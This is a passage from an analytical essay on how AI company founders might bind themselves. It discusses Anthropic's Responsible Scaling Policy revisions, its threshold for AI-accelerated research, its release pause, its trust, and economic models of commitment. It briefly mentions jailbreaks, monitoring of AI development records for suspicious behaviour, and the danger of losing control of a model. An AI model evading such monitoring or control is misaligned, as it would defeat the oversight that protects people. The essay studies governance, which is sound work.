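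Anthropic's founders have made a personal promise of this kind, though at a much later stage. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that they have committed to donating 80% of their wealth. This would cut what they can spend on themselves by four fifths, but it may not reduce the temptation by as much, since a founder who plans to give billions to causes she believes in has a respectable reason to want more billions. It also doesn't affect the attraction of running the company.

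Experimental evidence suggests that some people want to be held to their plans. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a new savings account. Each customer picked a date or a target amount and could not withdraw the money until reaching it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so customers received nothing extra for accepting the restriction.

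Of the 710 people offered an account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered an account, including those who declined, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were especially likely to accept, as one would expect if they were binding themselves.

This experiment is better evidence than the pensions and houses that Laibson pointed to, because the researchers could compare people who received the offer with similar people who didn't. But household savings are very different from control of an AI company, and nearly three-quarters of the customers who were offered a locked account declined it. Even a locked account can restrain people other than its owner, since it gives her a reason to refuse when a cousin asks for a loan.

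### When constitutions bind other people

Political theorists have had the same argument about constitutions. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, treated a constitution as a society's way of binding itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely took this back, because he had come to think that people who write constitutions mostly restrain others, such as their political opponents and later generations. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only other people.

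In Poland's 1921 constitution, the parties of the right made the presidency weak because they expected Józef Piłsudski, the country's military leader, to become president. They were binding an opponent rather than themselves, since they expected him to hold the power they limited.

The French Constituent Assembly's decision in May 1791 to bar all its own members from the next legislature looks much more like self-binding. The deputies lost seats that many of them would have wanted. But some royalists, who had little chance of re-election and so gave up little, supported the measure because it would also remove their opponents.

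Elster's objection applies to any group, because "we bind ourselves" may mean that some of us bind the rest. A company's founders are few, so they can all share an aim more easily. But they also write rules for investors, buyers and successors who take no part in drafting them.

### Investors, buyers and successors

On this reading, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects its leaders from investors. Israel told Time that the status makes it harder for shareholders to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit, but that he knew of no way for the public to sue the board for putting profit first. He called it "a flexibility, not a mandate". It gives directors more choices without taking any away from the founders. Weiss thinks even this protection adds little, given the discretion courts already allow directors of ordinary companies.

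A public benefit charter may matter more when somebody wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors weigh other things as well. Founders who fear a particular kind of buyer have good reason to want one, even if they trust themselves.

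KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have gone and their special voting stock no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve three-year terms. Companies once commonly used such staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at a single election. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company while enough of them remain, and that the trust will run it afterwards. If he is right, the restraint falls mainly on the founders' successors.

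The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to restrain their new owner. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) reported that before the sale they secured an agreement that an ethics board would control any AGI they built. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) described how DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. They argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021.

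DeepMind's founders may have been sincere about the danger, but they had already sold control of their company and were asking Google to give up its control. An independent board might have restrained the founders too, but its main effect would have been to take decisions away from Google, which funded DeepMind and could refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage because they could write their restraints into their governing documents before most of their investors arrived.

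### The co-founder across the table

Founders may also distrust one another. In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Elon Musk wanted to control. Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman about concerns that he and Brockman shared, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had said that he didn't want to control AGI in the end, but Sutskever told him that the proposed terms gave him a path to absolute control of it. Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, so Sutskever argued that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Sutskever also had doubts about Altman and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

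Sutskever could fear that Musk would later choose differently even if Musk wasn't lying. Parfit's young Russian signed away his land because he feared the same kind of change in himself. On its face, the email supports the view that founders bind other people, since Sutskever was worried about someone else's future choices.

But Musk left the board in February 2018, and a year later Sutskever and Brockman announced rules that limited directors' financial stakes and votes, including their own. A founder who wants to restrain a colleague can rarely get him to accept a rule that applies only to him. Even if she never doubted her own judgement, she may have to accept the same restraint herself, as countries do when they agree to disarm.

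### Who loses a power

Motives therefore can't separate the two readings. The useful test is whether the founders themselves lose a power that they would later want.

Founders bind themselves only when they give up a power they would otherwise hold. When OpenAI's investors agreed that the mission came before their returns, the founders lost nothing. When employees accepted a cap on their returns, founders with a stake lost something, but Altman, who had no equity, did not. He did give up votes that he could have used to stop the board from dismissing him, and when it dismissed him in November 2023, he found that he very much wanted to keep his job.

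To bind themselves, the founders must also lose the power while they are still at the company. Anthropic's trust restrains its founders now to the extent that it can elect a majority of directors whom they would not have chosen and who could replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. It doesn't restrain them in most other stockholder votes, where their special share carries 50.1% of the voting power, according to Anthropic's prospectus. A founder who keeps a majority of the votes on a question has not bound herself on that question, even if she sincerely fears her own future judgement. Sutskever and Brockman, who had started out worrying about Musk, did give up votes of their own.

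## The view that a company must stay free to change course

A founder who gives up a power can no longer use it, even when she would be right to. If Ulysses had spotted a reef that his oarsmen had missed and shouted to warn them, they would have mistaken his shouting for the begging they had orders to ignore, tied him tighter and rowed on.

The usual worry about binding an AI company is that less careful rivals will overtake it. If a company keeps a promise to stop when its safeguards fall behind, rivals that carry on will take its customers and researchers, and the most powerful models will then come from developers who made no such promise. Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It says that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose their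 ability to do safety research.

A rule can also go wrong even when a company has no rivals, because the people who wrote it knew less than their successors. When Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, large language models were little more than chat programs. Anthropic (2026) noted that by February 2026 the models could browse the web, run code and operate computers.

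### A promise with a way out

The founder with β = 0.5 can show when freedom is worth having. On an ordinary day, skipping the safety delay gains her 6 at once and costs her 10 later. She values that at −2 in advance but at +1 on the day, so she skips. Now add a probability p that a careless rival is about to take the lead. In that case, skipping gains her 6 at once and another 2 later, because people use her model instead of his more dangerous one. In advance, she values that at

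0.5 × (6 + 2) = +4

so this time skipping is right.

If she binds herself completely, she never skips, and the arrangement is worth 0. If she keeps her discretion, she skips whether or not the rival appears, which is worth

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

Discretion therefore beats full binding once p exceeds 1/3.

An escape clause can do better than either full binding or discretion. Suppose she can override her commitment on the day by paying a fee of 2. On an ordinary day, skipping is worth only 1 to her, so she doesn't pay. When the rival is about to take the lead, skipping is worth 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 on the day, so she pays and skips. In advance, that outcome is worth 0.5 × (6 + 2 − 2) = 3, so the clause is worth 3p. It beats full binding whenever there is any chance that the rival will be about to take the lead, and it beats discretion as long as p is below 2/3. Above 2/3, ordinary days are so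 rare that she would rather give in on them than pay the fee each time the rival is about to take the lead.

The fee must be more than 1, or she will pay it on ordinary days, and less than 7, or she will never pay it. Within that range, a lower fee is better. A fee of just over 1 makes the clause worth about 3.5p, which is better than discretion until p reaches about 0.8.

She could avoid the fee if outsiders could tell whether the rival was about to take the lead. She would then write that exception into the rule, and it would be worth 4p.

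| Arrangement | Value in advance | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full binding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | 6p − 2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Escape clause with a fee of 2 | 3p | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Exception that outsiders can check | 4p | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, added an escape clause to Rogoff's theory of the strict central banker. The government can overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. After a small shock, overruling him isn't worth the penalty, so he does as he thinks best. After a very large one it would be, and he knows this, so he changes policy just enough to avoid being overruled. This removes the strict banker's worst feature, his stubbornness in a crisis, and the best penalty is neither zero nor prohibitive. In her model the government never actually overrules him. By the same reasoning,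 a company's guardian that nobody has ever overruled may be strong, or may have learned how much it must concede to avoid being overruled.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos studied a saver who is tempted to overspend but may also have real needs that nobody else can verify. A contract with an exception for real needs wouldn't work, because she would claim the exception whenever she was tempted. They showed that, under a condition on how her needs are likely to vary, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving and complete freedom above it. Fines don't improve on this, since she would also pay them when her need was real. An AI company could apply the idea by never relaxing some safeguards and using its judgement about the rest.

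### What a company pays for changing its mind

An AI company pays no fee for overriding its own safety policy, but it has to explain the change in public, spend time getting approval, and deal with staff who leave or stop believing what it tells them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed an escape clause of this kind in 2023. A company could keep developing more powerful models if it thought its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe, which most chief executives would be reluctant to do.

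Damage to reputation has one advantage over a cash penalty. If observers can tell a real emergency from an excuse, they will forgive the company in an emergency and punish it otherwise. But lost trust hurts later, so a present-biased founder gives it too little weight when deciding. The damage also falls on the whole company, and the person who makes the decision may bear little of it. Changing course can instead require a vote, as with Anthropic's trust, which a large enough majority of stockholders can change without the trustees' consent.

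### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards for models with particular dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* restated this as the company's "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels.

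On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. In version 3.0 of the policy, it separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious set "unilaterally". It did keep a minimum of the kind that Amador and his colleagues recommend, committing to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, though it reserved the right to change the specifics.

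Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards the higher levels called for. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily meet them, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

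Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case for the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the new version. He wrote that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone. He hoped the policies would push companies to work harder on safeguards and give regulators something to copy.

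He reported some success on the first of those hopes. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, without something like the policy. He thought this was mainly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly committed to the goal, and less because they feared a pause. But he also worried that the policy had drawn effort toward stopping the theft of models and away from duller security work that might have mattered more.

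Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the threat of a pause could bias Anthropic's own judgement. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think his colleagues had made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked the position they were in.

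The founder in the numerical example had no such option, because everyone could see whether she had skipped the delay. At Anthropic, the people who would suffer from a pause also decided whether the conditions for one had arrived. A heavier penalty therefore makes a dishonest finding more tempting. That supports Karnofsky's case for a lighter penalty, but it equally supports keeping the penalty and having an outsider make the finding.

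Karnofsky also explained why he preferred to revise the policy openly rather than keep the promise until Anthropic had to use an escape clause. He thought working to two incompatible plans would confuse staff, and he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He expected other companies to conclude that they could scrap their own commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. This has some force as an argument about self-binding, since people usually judge better before a temptation reaches its peak. But by his own account the pressure was already distorting the work every day, so Anthropic had little of that advantage when it made the decision.

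### The critics' reply

Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if its rivals didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had still come to think the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied them to a mast. He said they had presented it as a firm commitment, unlike vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. None of them had told him that it depended on other companies adopting the same policy, a condition he argued Anthropic could have written into the text. He also argued that people who can change a commitment whenever they like haven't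 committed themselves to anything.

Another commenter thought Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on, including when they chose where to work. Kydland and Prescott described this situation, in which people have already acted on a promise by the time its maker breaks it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in the claim, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, since this revision had taken a year of hard work after he started pushing for it in February 2025.

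Taking a year is a real drawback, but small changes are easier to make. Anthropic's website lists five versions of the policy that took effect between February and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. If so, this also harms other companies, because people will be less inclined to believe them.

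One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought it had been obvious from the start that incentives would push Anthropic to give up safeguards. The commenter argued that the company should now say so as loudly as it can and tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky agreed in his essay that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but another reader complained that he had buried this in a single sentence. A defender of Anthropic replied that the new policy was itself a way to press for regulation, because it requires the company to publish its risks, sets out what the whole industry would need to do and invites outsiders to judge.

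### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help, or if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. On 10 November 2026 the company said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

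The judgement was close. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. It thought it plausible that the company had crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A company that wanted to find itself just below the line would have had room to do so, but in November Anthropic found that it had crossed it. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would find it easier to be honest once the consequences were less severe. It fits equally well with the possibility that the finding no longer had much consequence for the company.

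Under the new policy, meeting the threshold leads to more safety work and disclosure but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Zinner lists ambitious research on security, comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. Under the old policy, a similar threshold for AI research would have required Anthropic to pause unless it had safeguards that Karnofsky thought it couldn't plausibly achieve in time.

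Three weeks later, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing to pause, though nothing in its policy required it to. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

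The pause is the best evidence so far for leaving a company free to change course. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The pause went further than he expected. But the old promise covered training as well as release. Stopping general release does not by itself stop a company from using its newest models to speed up its own research, which is the danger the threshold concerns. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also end it at any time.

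### Temptation that looks like learning

A real founder has to judge whether a rival is about to take the lead while she badly wants to launch, and temptation will usually feel to her as if she has learned something. This is the hardest part of the problem, and the example and the models of Lohmann and of Amador and his colleagues leave it out. The founder in the example already knows whether the rival is about to take the lead.

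Suppose that on a proportion q of ordinary days she persuades herself that the rival is about to take the lead when he isn't. She then pays the fee of 2 and skips the delay, which in advance is worth

0.5 × (6 − 2 − 10) = −3

and the value of the escape clause falls from 3p to

3p − 3q(1 − p)

With p = 0.5, the clause beats discretion only if she deceives herself on fewer than a third of ordinary days. If she deceives herself on all of them, she acts as she would under discretion and also pays the fee. A larger fee doesn't help much, because once she believes in the rival she will pay any fee up to 7.

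Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions show how hard it is to tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because it was tempted to loosen it. In 2024 the company missed its three-month model-testing deadline by three days, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, it amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Karnofsky thought such protection would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

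When a company drops a promise, such as Anthropic's promise to pause or OpenAI's cap on profits, four questions can help judge whether it was right to do so. Could its leaders have foreseen the reason when they made the promise? Does the change favour the people who decided on it? Did they offer anything of equal weight in return? Did someone without a stake make the decision? A company that does badly on all four may still be right to drop the promise, but it needs much better evidence than its own conviction.

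Anthropic could have foreseen most of its reasons for changing course. METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky helped to develop, discussed careless rivals. Anthropic also recognised at the time that one company probably couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time these were needed. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The main new information was how inconclusive the tests would be. That is a good reason to change the tests but a weaker reason to give up the pause, although Karnofsky would answer that a pause achieves little if nobody else finds the evidence convincing.

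The change clearly favoured the company and its owners. It came eight months before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it removed the possibility of a compulsory halt. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The measures Anthropic offered in return have some substance. It promised risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. It has met some of the goals, including one for an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders to whom it offers rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished this in October, almost three months early. In April the company also gave its trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report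 and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These measures make it easier to see what the company is doing and to embarrass it, but none of them would halt a model. They restrain the company less than the promise they replaced, unless Karnofsky is right that no leading company would ever have kept such a promise.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees, whom Anthropic meant to have no financial stake, could therefore advise on changes but not vote on them. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion was astonished that so few people had mentioned what he stood to gain from a stock market listing. His argument may still be sound, but a founder trying to bind herself would keep someone in his position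 away from the decision.

On these answers, the revision looks more like removing a restraint than fixing it. Anthropic did add one rule that would help with later decisions. If it wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because its rivals' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

### Promises that hold only if rivals make them too

If rivals may ignore a company's promise to be careful, the company can make the promise conditional on their being careful too. This is the exception in the numerical example that outsiders can check, and in theory it is better than every other arrangement.

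*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models how such promises might work. Two teams race for a prize. A team that ignores precautions saves money and moves s times as fast as a careful one, but it may lose everything in a disaster. Together, the two teams do better by being careful if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. But as teams copy whoever is doing well, most end up careful only if the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the probability is between the two, everyone would gain from caution, but most teams are careless.

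The researchers then let the teams make a pact before the race, which took effect only if both agreed. A team that joined and then cheated lost speed as punishment, while a team that refused to join could take risks without penalty. Between 33% and 78%, the pact produced more caution than punishment alone. Below 33%, where taking risks is better for everyone, the pact did less harm than punishing every team that took risks.

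Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains promises like this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

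These promises reverse the burden of proof in METR's clause, which required a company to keep its promise unless it could justify an exception. Anthropic is bound only if it has strong evidence that a condition holds, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. Karnofsky thought it would be reckless for Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about competitors, because it can't see what they do internally. He regarded the promises as a signal of intent and expected them to do little good or harm.

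He also doubts that rivals want a pact at all. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. This fits the model, in which a team that puts the risk of disaster below 33% sees nothing to gain from mutual caution. Such a team would need evidence about the danger before it joined a pact, and Anthropic gave inconclusive tests as one of its reasons for dropping its own promise.

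In Han and colleagues' study, either the other team or an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes a team that breaks the pact. Anthropic's conditional promises have no other party, and Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions apply.

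## The view that a private charter cannot hold the people who wrote it

Anthropic could avoid judging its own case by letting a guardian decide, much as society in Rogoff's model appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than society is. But whoever appoints a guardian can often replace them, and several economists and lawyers doubt that such arrangements can restrain the people who set them up.

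### Replacing the banker

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), McCallum argued that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the motive for breaking a promise. A government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low also can't be trusted to enforce a contract that requires the central banker to do so.

McCallum also argued that a central bank without a binding rule need not give in to temptation, since it could choose not to surprise people. That may be true, but it does little to reassure a founder who doubts her own resolve.

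Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, analyzed a case where a government can change the central banker's terms but incurs a loss by doing so. Rotondi (2000), in a reply with the same main title, sets out the model. The government announces a penalty fᵃ that the banker will pay for each point of inflation, and employers and workers then agree on wages. The government may then change the penalty to f, at a loss to itself of ½φ(f − fᵃ)², before the banker chooses inflation. A higher φ means a larger loss for the same change in the penalty.

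With the numbers from the earlier inflation example (b = λ = 1 and k = 2), a penalty of 2 would bring inflation down to zero if the government stuck to it. Once wages are fixed, however, the government prefers to apply only part of what it announced:

f = [2φ/(1 + 2φ)] fᵃ

People foresee this. The government chooses its announcement with their reaction in mind, and inflation ends up at

π = 2/(1 + 4φ)

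| Cost of changing the terms (φ) | Penalty announced | Penalty applied | Inflation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| ¼ | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

If the government loses nothing by changing the terms, delegation achieves nothing, as McCallum said. Any loss from changing them helps, but no finite loss brings inflation all the way to zero. The government also announces a harsher penalty than it needs, because it knows it will soften the penalty later. A founder who expects to weaken her guardian might likewise write a stricter charter than she wants.

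Jensen's other, stranger result is that delegation can weaken a government's incentive to keep its word. Suppose a government that breaks a promise loses its reputation for one period, like Barro and Gordon's central banker. Without delegation, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so it will keep its word if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. (Barro and Gordon's own version was less favourable to reputation.) With delegation and φ = 1, it gains only 0.33 by breaking the promise, but it also loses only 0.4, because the institution still holds inflation down after the government's reputation is gone. The government must now value the next period at least 83% as much as the present one. By the same logic, a founder has less to lose by causing a scandal if the trust would survive it in weakened form.

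### When undoing the arrangement costs enough

Persson and Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, replied that replacing the banker only has to be hard "within the time horizon of existing nominal contracts". Surprise inflation is useful only until workers can renegotiate their wages, so the opportunity will have passed if replacing the banker takes longer than that.

Rotondi replies that Jensen ignored the banker's reputation. An independent banker who has publicly committed to low inflation may keep the public's trust even when people doubt the government. The cost of replacing him can then be high without being prohibitive. In *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, Driffill and Rotondi found that delegation with replacement costs can sustain zero inflation in economies too impatient to sustain it otherwise. This is encouraging for a present-biased founder, who is impatient in much the same way.

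These replies assume that the banker is hard to replace. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) asked why, and answered that political institutions, such as the separation of powers, can slow down a renegotiation, make it less rewarding or prevent it. They regarded the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation.

A slow amendment process helps a company resist a short temptation. If amending the charter takes six months, a founder can't use an amendment to rush out a model before a rival's launch next month. But if she expects the charter to be inconvenient for years, she can start amending it today. The financial and competitive pressures in AI last for years, so the delay matters less than whether an amendment needs the consent of someone who gains nothing from it. Even then, she may be able to win that person over instead of removing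 them. Rotondi mentions a similar worry among economists, that a government might secretly compensate a central banker for allowing inflation.

A guardian may also need allies. Rotondi cites the economist Adam Posen, who argued that a central bank's independence is not enough unless a coalition in society will defend it. He thought the financial community played this role, though other economists dispute his evidence. At an AI company, the groups with the most leverage may want the guardian to lose.

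### Staff and partners who share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. The term "amoral drift" comes from a 2017 paper by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments.

Suppose a clean company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise its profits by polluting offers $110. A woman with one share would happily give up the extra $10 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But her share almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she feels hardly any responsibility for it and takes the money. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins, even if every one of them would have preferred a clean company. Directors who want to keep their jobs may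 therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales added that directors tend to believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can start polluting without any bidder.

They suggested that a founder could resist it with charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders. The Harvard chapter's objection is that an AI company also has to worry about *superstakeholders*, the chapter's term for employees and suppliers who hold a large claim on the company's future profits and provide something it can't do without.

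An AI start-up pays partly in shares because it needs scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power before it earns enough to pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business with such uncertain prospects. An employee who receives only a salary usually wants a stable employer, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails. Shares give her a large part of the winnings if the gamble succeeds, and a skilled AI researcher can quickly find another job if it fails. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

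Superstakeholders can also do more damage than investors. A research team can walk out, and a cloud provider can switch off the servers. In 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft switched off its servers.

Ulysses' crew could refuse to untie him because they couldn't hear the song. Employees paid in shares are less able to hold a company to its charter, because they are tempted by the money too. The same is true of founders. Greg Brockman, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 rules on conflicts of interest, testified in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

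The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The chapter relies mostly on the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, and it describes its own account of what happened as speculation. The staff may have been protecting their shares, or they may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the board.

The chapter also considers ways to change what superstakeholders want. A company could give employees more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it caused accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust, because the board might also have drifted. Such awards usually pay out after three years, but some dangers may take decades to appear.

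A more ingenious idea is for the company to borrow at low interest, using debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The company could pay its staff in cash from the loan, and anyone who did hold shares would lose part of their stake if the mission were dropped. This is a commitment device because the penalty falls on the people who would otherwise push for the change. The difficulty is finding lenders who will accept a low return. There may be enough of them to fund a small company, but probably not Anthropic, which has just raised more than $90 billion from ordinary investors.

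Since its listing, Anthropic has also had the scattered shareholders that Hart and Zingales worried about. A hostile bidder would struggle while the founders' special share outvotes everyone else on most matters. The effect on staff is harder to predict. Employees who sell their shares will have less reason to care about profit, but those who keep them can now check the share price every day to see how much a cautious decision has cost them.

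### Who may take the company to court

An independent board can also drift from its mission. In an article about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, asked who would prevent this. He argued that a company's commitment is credible only if outsiders have both the power to enforce it and a strong incentive to do so.

A detailed contract can't replace the board's judgment. It could forbid particular transactions, such as licensing technology to a for-profit firm or giving executives stock options. But nobody can specify in advance which chief executive to hire, when to fire her, or how to balance safety against revenue in an unforeseen situation. The board must therefore keep a lot of discretion, and how it uses that discretion depends on who its members are and what outside pressure they face.

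In Delaware, stockholders are the outsiders who can sue over a public benefit corporation's mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A wealthy critic could therefore buy enough stock to sue, which qualifies the remark by Anthropic's general counsel that he knew of no way for the public to do so. Winning would be much harder, since courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. A stockholder who sued to delay a profitable model would also lower the value of her own shares if she won.

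Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so its creator must choose someone who can. According to the trust's lawyers, that power belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Harvard chapter calls this "curious". Stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the business, but presumably not trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable.

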